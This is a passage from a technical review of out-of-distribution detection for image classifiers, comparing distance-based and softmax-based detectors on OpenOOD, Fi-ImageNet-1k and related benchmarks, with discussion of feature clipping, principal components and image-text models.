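| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 82.6% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 78.7% | 91.3% | 72.1% | 92.7% |

k-NN was the best of these scores on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 but was five points worse than the softmax baseline for ImageNet-1K. ASH moved in the opposite direction, from last place on CIFAR-10 to first on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method wins everywhere.

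ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K share their OOD test sets, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how a larger task affects detection. ImageNet-1K has five times as many classes, and its feature vectors have 2,048 entries instead of 512. Between the smaller task and the larger one, k-NN lost 10.5 points on near-OOD inputs and softmax lost 7.3, while on far-OOD inputs k-NN lost 3.0 and softmax 4.9. If longer vectors were the main problem for distances, k-NN should have lost more than softmax on both. But the networks also differ in architecture and training, so this is weak evidence.

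The benchmark paper's main table reports only AUROC. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) reports FPR95 for several detectors run on OpenOOD's saved networks, averaged over SVHN, iSUN, Textures and Places365.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 31.5% | 57.0% |
| Energy | 42.2% | 54.7% |
| k-NN | 24.1% | 53.3% |
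| Mahalanobis | 33.4% | 73.6% |
| ViM | 25.7% | 50.5% |

k-NN's lead over the energy score shrinks from 18 points on CIFAR-10 to less than two on CIFAR-100. (The paper defines ID as the positive class but uses OpenOOD's software, and OpenOOD treats OOD as positive, so these figures are safest to compare with one another.)

Methods that change the training also have mixed results. CIDER trains a network to form compact, well-separated classes, which ought to help distance-based detection. Compared with k-NN on an ordinary network, it gained two points of far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K but lost two on near-OOD, and it did worse on both for ImageNet-200. Generalized ODIN, which came closest to SNN in Ghosal and colleagues' tests, beat k-NN on far-OOD inputs for both CIFAR datasets but was almost five points behind on ImageNet-1K (85.5% against 90.2%).

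This is a reason for caution about SNN, whose largest published test used 100 ImageNet classes, but it does not prove that SNN would fail on all 1,000. Where no official weights existed for ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network for 30 epochs instead of training one from scratch, which may put training-based methods at a disadvantage.

### Why similar classes are hard for every distance

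A classifier lowers its loss by giving all images of a class similar feature vectors, even when the images differ in other ways. A dog of an unfamiliar breed shares most of the features common to known breeds, so its vector tends to be close to theirs. The detector must accept 95% of in-distribution images, including unusual ones at the edge of each class, so it also accepts any image of a new breed that is no farther out.

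Because the distance is computed from squared differences, halving the shift in a coordinate cuts its contribution to a quarter. In the earlier Gaussian example, a shift in all 100 coordinates gave a gap of 14 standard deviations between ID and OOD distances. For a near-OOD input with half that shift in half the coordinates, the gap is only 1.8.

Switching to another distance helps only if it gives more weight to the directions in which the new class differs, and those depend on the class. Low-variance and residual directions mostly reveal an unfamiliar texture or medium, which a near-OOD photograph lacks. In the ImageNet-1K results, AUROC was 19 points lower on near-OOD than on far-OOD inputs for k-NN and 21 points lower for ViM, but only nine points lower for softmax and relative Mahalanobis distance. Much of what k-NN and ViM detect in the far-OOD sets therefore seems to be absent from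 the near-OOD ones. SNN matched but did not beat the energy score in its only published near-OOD test, which fits this pattern.

*RankOOD* (2025) reports FPR95 on OpenOOD's test sets with 200 ImageNet classes as ID data. Softmax had 54.8% on near-OOD and 35.4% on far-OOD inputs, and Mahalanobis distance had 79.1% and 61.7%. The labels "near" and "far" are only a rough guide to difficulty, though. Softmax had a similar FPR95 on NINCO, a near-OOD set (43.7%), and Textures, a far-OOD set (44.6%), while Mahalanobis distance had a much higher FPR95 on NINCO (74.6%) than on Textures (58.2%).

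Detectors also make the opposite mistake of rejecting familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding corrupted, redrawn and newly collected images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the ID data. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points for most methods, and for softmax it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A detector that relies on texture or medium is likely to have this problem.

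### Clipping extreme training features

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame a minority of stored training features with extreme values. They found that these values lay closer to OOD features than to ID ones on average, the reverse of what a distance detector needs. Their remedy, FBE, clips each coordinate of the stored vectors to a range around its mean:

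$$z^*_{ij}=\min\big(\max(z_{ij},\ \mu_j-d_j),\ \mu_j+d_j\big)$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the mean of feature $j$ over the training images, and $d_j$ is a chosen percentile of the deviations from it. If a feature has a mean of 1 and $d_j=2$, a stored value of 7 becomes 3. The test vector does not change.

FBE works with several distance methods. The main results are for FBE with NNGuide, which combines nearest-neighbour similarity with the class outputs. The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

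| OOD dataset | Energy | k-NN | NNGuide | NNGuide with FBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 20.9% | 30.4% | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| SUN | 46.9% | 51.1% | 31.2% | 29.6% |
| Places | 51.2% | 60.7% | 38.2% | 37.8% |
| Textures | 39.4% | 15.6% | 24.7% | 20.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 42.2% | 36.6% | 33.1% | 29.9% |
| Average | 40.1% | 38.9% | 27.9% | 25.3% |

The gain from clipping is consistent but small, averaging 2.6 points and only 0.9 on CIFAR-10. Most of the lead over plain k-NN comes from NNGuide. The gain from clipping shrinks to about one point when the detector uses ReAct, an older method that clips the activations of test images.

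Liu and colleagues present FBE as a remedy for near-OOD inputs, but their near-OOD set is iNaturalist, which is a far-OOD set in OpenOOD v1.5. iNaturalist was also the easiest of the five sets for the energy score. The results therefore do not show whether clipping helps with classes that resemble the training classes.

The theoretical support for FBE's gains is a simulation in which clipping made a training vector more likely to lie closer to an ID input than to an OOD one. The simulation draws the training vector at random, but k-NN uses only the nearest ones, so an extreme vector affects k-NN only if it is among them. FBE keeps every coordinate, so its gains do not depend on removing dimensions. They fit best with the view that unusually large feature values distort distances.

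The baselines in this paper also show why methods should be compared on the same networks. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a ResNet-18, ViM had an FPR95 of 83.2% on iSUN. Stoica and colleagues measured 21.1% for the same method and test set on OpenOOD's ResNet-18 networks.

### The objection that the features lack the information

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that no adjustment of this kind can solve the problem. Training a classifier does not require it to learn features that separate its classes from unseen ones. If an ID image and an OOD image have the same feature vector, they get the same score under every metric and in every subspace.

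In one demonstration, a ResNet-18 learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and when it was given pictures of dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, little better than chance.

To estimate how common this is, the paper trained a linear classifier on labeled ID and OOD features to tell them apart. A real detector never has such labels, so the paper treats the classifier's AUROC on new images as the best any feature-based detector could achieve, and calls the shortfall from 100% irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, the shortfall was substantial for the ResNets and vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K.

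"Irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss structure that a distance would find. Suppose ID vectors fill a small disc and OOD vectors form a ring around it. The distance to the nearest training vector separates the two groups perfectly, although no straight line can. I would read the measurement as an estimate of how much information is easy to extract.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, share the view that supervised features lead to irreducible errors on near-OOD inputs. They also prove that, for almost any single score, one can construct distributions that differ from the ID data but produce exactly the same scores. For example, if ID points are spread evenly around a circle and the score is the distance from its centre, points confined to the upper half of the circle score the same.

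The theorem proves that such distributions exist, but it doesn't show that real OOD images follow one of them. It also applies to a list of several scores, unless the list uniquely identifies each input. Jaziri and colleagues propose such a list, computed while a diffusion model removes noise from an image. Its main advantage is that it distinguishes between types of OOD input. In their CIFAR-10 tests, existing detectors already separated ID from OOD images well, but gave similar scores to very different kinds of OOD image.

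### Changing the dimension with the network fixed

The same critical paper tests the effect of dimension fairly directly. It uses features from four trained networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers, and computes Mahalanobis distance on only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components. For each OOD dataset, it keeps the number of components that gives the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier trained with the correct in-distribution and OOD labels.

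The choice of components did not transfer between OOD datasets. For the smaller vision transformer, 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. All three tests used the same network and number of dimensions, so if fewer dimensions helped in themselves, all three should have improved. The result fits much better with the view that irrelevant directions harm detection, and that which ones are irrelevant depends on the OOD data, than with the view that high dimension weakens distances.

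The test has two limitations. The paper computed the principal components from ID and OOD features together, so the OOD data influenced both the directions and their number. It also did not compare them with random projections of the same dimension, which would have separated the effect of dimension from the effect of the choice of directions.

Another experiment kept all 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and changed only the covariance matrix, moving it in steps towards equal variance in every direction. The Gaussian model fitted the ID data worse at each step, yet its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. The number of dimensions stayed the same, so it cannot explain the improvement. The result also undermines arguments that link detection to accurate density estimates, including the bound that Ghosal and colleagues use to motivate SNN.

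### Replies from the defenders of features

One reply to the objection that features need not separate unseen classes is that classifiers often learn more than their task requires. A network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks is an extreme case, since it has only one animal class. With the ten CIFAR-10 classes, k-NN reached a near-OOD AUROC of 90.6% in OpenOOD. *Activation Subspaces for Out of Distribution Detection* found useful signal even in directions that barely affect the class scores. The objection is valid, but it does not show how often features separate unseen classes.

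Defenders can also point out that existing distances may not use all the information the features contain. Stoica and colleagues propose a score based on how far a feature vector would have to move for the network to choose another class:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{y\neq \hat y}\frac{\lVert c_y(x)-h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)-\mu\rVert}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $c_y(x)$ is a nearby vector that the network assigns to class $y$, $\mu$ is the mean training vector and $C$ is the number of classes. OOD inputs tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, so they get low scores. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 networks, one version had an average FPR95 of 13.8%, compared with 53.3% for k-NN on the same features.

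If other researchers can reproduce this result, most of k-NN's errors on those test sets were avoidable. However, the same version did worse than k-NN on CIFAR-10 (29.5% against 24.1%). All the test sets were also far-OOD by OpenOOD's criteria for CIFAR, so the experiment did not cover near-OOD inputs, for which the objection is most plausible.

A third reply concerns scores that measure only uncertainty about the class. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared OOD images separately with ID images that the network had classified correctly and with those it had misclassified. The AUROC of softmax fell from 90.7% with the correctly classified images to 67.7% with the misclassified ones, but k-NN's fell only from 89.1% to 84.0%. Distances in feature space therefore measure something besides uncertainty about the class.

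### Features from large pretrained models

A network trained on far more varied data is more likely to learn features that separate unseen classes. Zhang and colleagues compared three vision transformers of the same size on ImageNet-1K, using scores from the class outputs. DINOv2, with only a linear classifier added on top, beat the ordinary supervised network in every OOD test. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, clearly beat the supervised network on far-OOD inputs but not on near-OOD ones.

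Larger models reduce the problem but do not remove it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the softmax score had an FPR95 of 77.4% on ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 model. On the DINOv2 features, even the linear classifier trained with in- and out-of-distribution labels fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC. Practical detectors did worse, but choosing the right principal components closed much of the gap between them and this classifier. With better features, the main difficulty shifts from missing information to knowing which directions to use.

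Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) present the hardest recent test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that are labeled as an ImageNet class but show something else, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labeled as an electric ray. At least two annotators had to agree on what each image showed. Because the images come from the same collection as the ID data, a detector cannot rely on differences in source or style.

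They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks with classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the lowest FPR95 for five of them, with ID as the positive class. "Scaled" means the detector first divides each feature vector by its length, as in *Mahalanobis++*.

| Network | Training before ImageNet-1K | Best detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | Relative Mahalanobis, scaled | 80.2% |
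| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K labels | Mahalanobis, scaled | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | Images without labels | ViM | 68.7% |
| EVA02-L | Images without labels, then ImageNet-21K labels | Mahalanobis, scaled | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | Images without labels | Relative Mahalanobis, scaled | 64.4% |

Scaled Mahalanobis scores performed best on six of the eight networks, but the lead over the next detector was only 2.1 points on ResNet-50 and 2.8 on DINOv3-7B. With 655 images, the standard error of each rate is almost two points. DINOv3-7B represents an image with 4,096 numbers, twice as many as ResNet-50, yet it had the lowest false-positive rate, so longer vectors did not always make detection worse.

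Some of the detectors' errors may come from mislabelled training images. ImageNet's training images went through a similar labelling process, so they presumably contain similar mistakes. If the labelling error rate is the same as in the validation set, about 16,000 training images show objects from outside the 1,000 classes. A detector may then miss a fish because the network was trained on images of that fish under the wrong label.

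The same networks score much better on older test sets. With EVA02-L, the best detector for each dataset had an FPR95 of 1.2% on iNaturalist plants, 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. These figures are optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detectors using the test results. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, so it had probably already seen the supposedly unseen classes. In the 2025 critique, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped suddenly for models with this kind of pretraining.

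Image-text models offer another way to detect unseen classes, which is to name them. NegLabel, a method for such models, compares an image with the names of the ID classes and with a list of other labels:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c}e^{\cos(x,\,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c}e^{\cos(x,\,t_c)/\tau}+\sum_{m}e^{\cos(x,\,\hat t_m)/\tau}}$$

The vectors $t_c$ represent the ID names and $\hat t_m$ the other labels. With $\tau=0.01$, raising a label's cosine similarity by 0.01 multiplies its contribution by about 2.7. An image that matches "Denison barb" better than any ImageNet class therefore gets a low score.

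The next table gives FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k for SigLIP2-g, the strongest image-text model in the comparison.

| Information given to the detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| ID class names only | 71.8% |
| 5,000 labels from a general dictionary | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 similar classes suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
| The true labels of the OOD images | 6.0% |

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the features are good enough and that the list of labels limits performance. This answers the objection for large image-text models, but not for a classifier trained only on ID classes, because SigLIP2-g learned from captions to distinguish many more things. The result in the last row also requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images will show. The best usable list lowered the false-positive rate by 20 points, mostly because it contained close relatives of the known classes, whereas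 the dictionary method picks labels far from them.

The evidence for text comes from smaller and older models. BART, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had an FPR95 of about 95% on sentence pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% on pairs based on Wikipedia questions, using scores from the class outputs. The first result is less alarming because the caption dataset uses the same three answers as the training data, which makes its pairs familiar classes in a new style by OpenOOD's definition. Talur and colleagues showed with RoBERTa that distances in a language model's hidden states can work well, but their tests used narrow sets of requests to chatbots.

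### Which rankings are stable and which reverse

Krumpl and colleagues measured stability by running 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and training recipe explained another 21%. Without the near-OOD sets, on which all detectors perform poorly, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

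SCALE had the best average rank but was unreliable. Like ASH and ReAct, it did best or nearly best on the ordinary ResNet-50, on which researchers usually develop such methods, and got worse with newer training recipes that change the pattern of activations. Distance-based methods were steadier. fDBD, which estimates the distance to the boundaries between classes, scored only about two points of AUROC lower on average than it did on the ordinary network. For networks with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods such as k-NN and relative Mahalanobis distance.

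The choice of test sets can reverse a ranking even when the architecture stays the same. GRAM, which compares correlations between activations in many layers, was among the best detectors in this study. In OpenOOD v1.5 it was among the worst on ImageNet-1K, with a near-OOD AUROC of 61.7%. This study, the newer of the two, also averages over handwritten digits, clothing pictures and synthetic images, which may favour GRAM.

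On ResNets, relative Mahalanobis distance beat plain Mahalanobis distance in all eight of OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD averages. The 2025 critique found that it brought little or no improvement on vision transformers and sometimes made detection worse. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, also performed much worse on transformers. Scaled Mahalanobis distance has held up better on new networks. With EVA02-L, it had the lowest FPR95 of the 21 detectors on seven of 15 test sets, including NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k, while k-NN was not the best on any.
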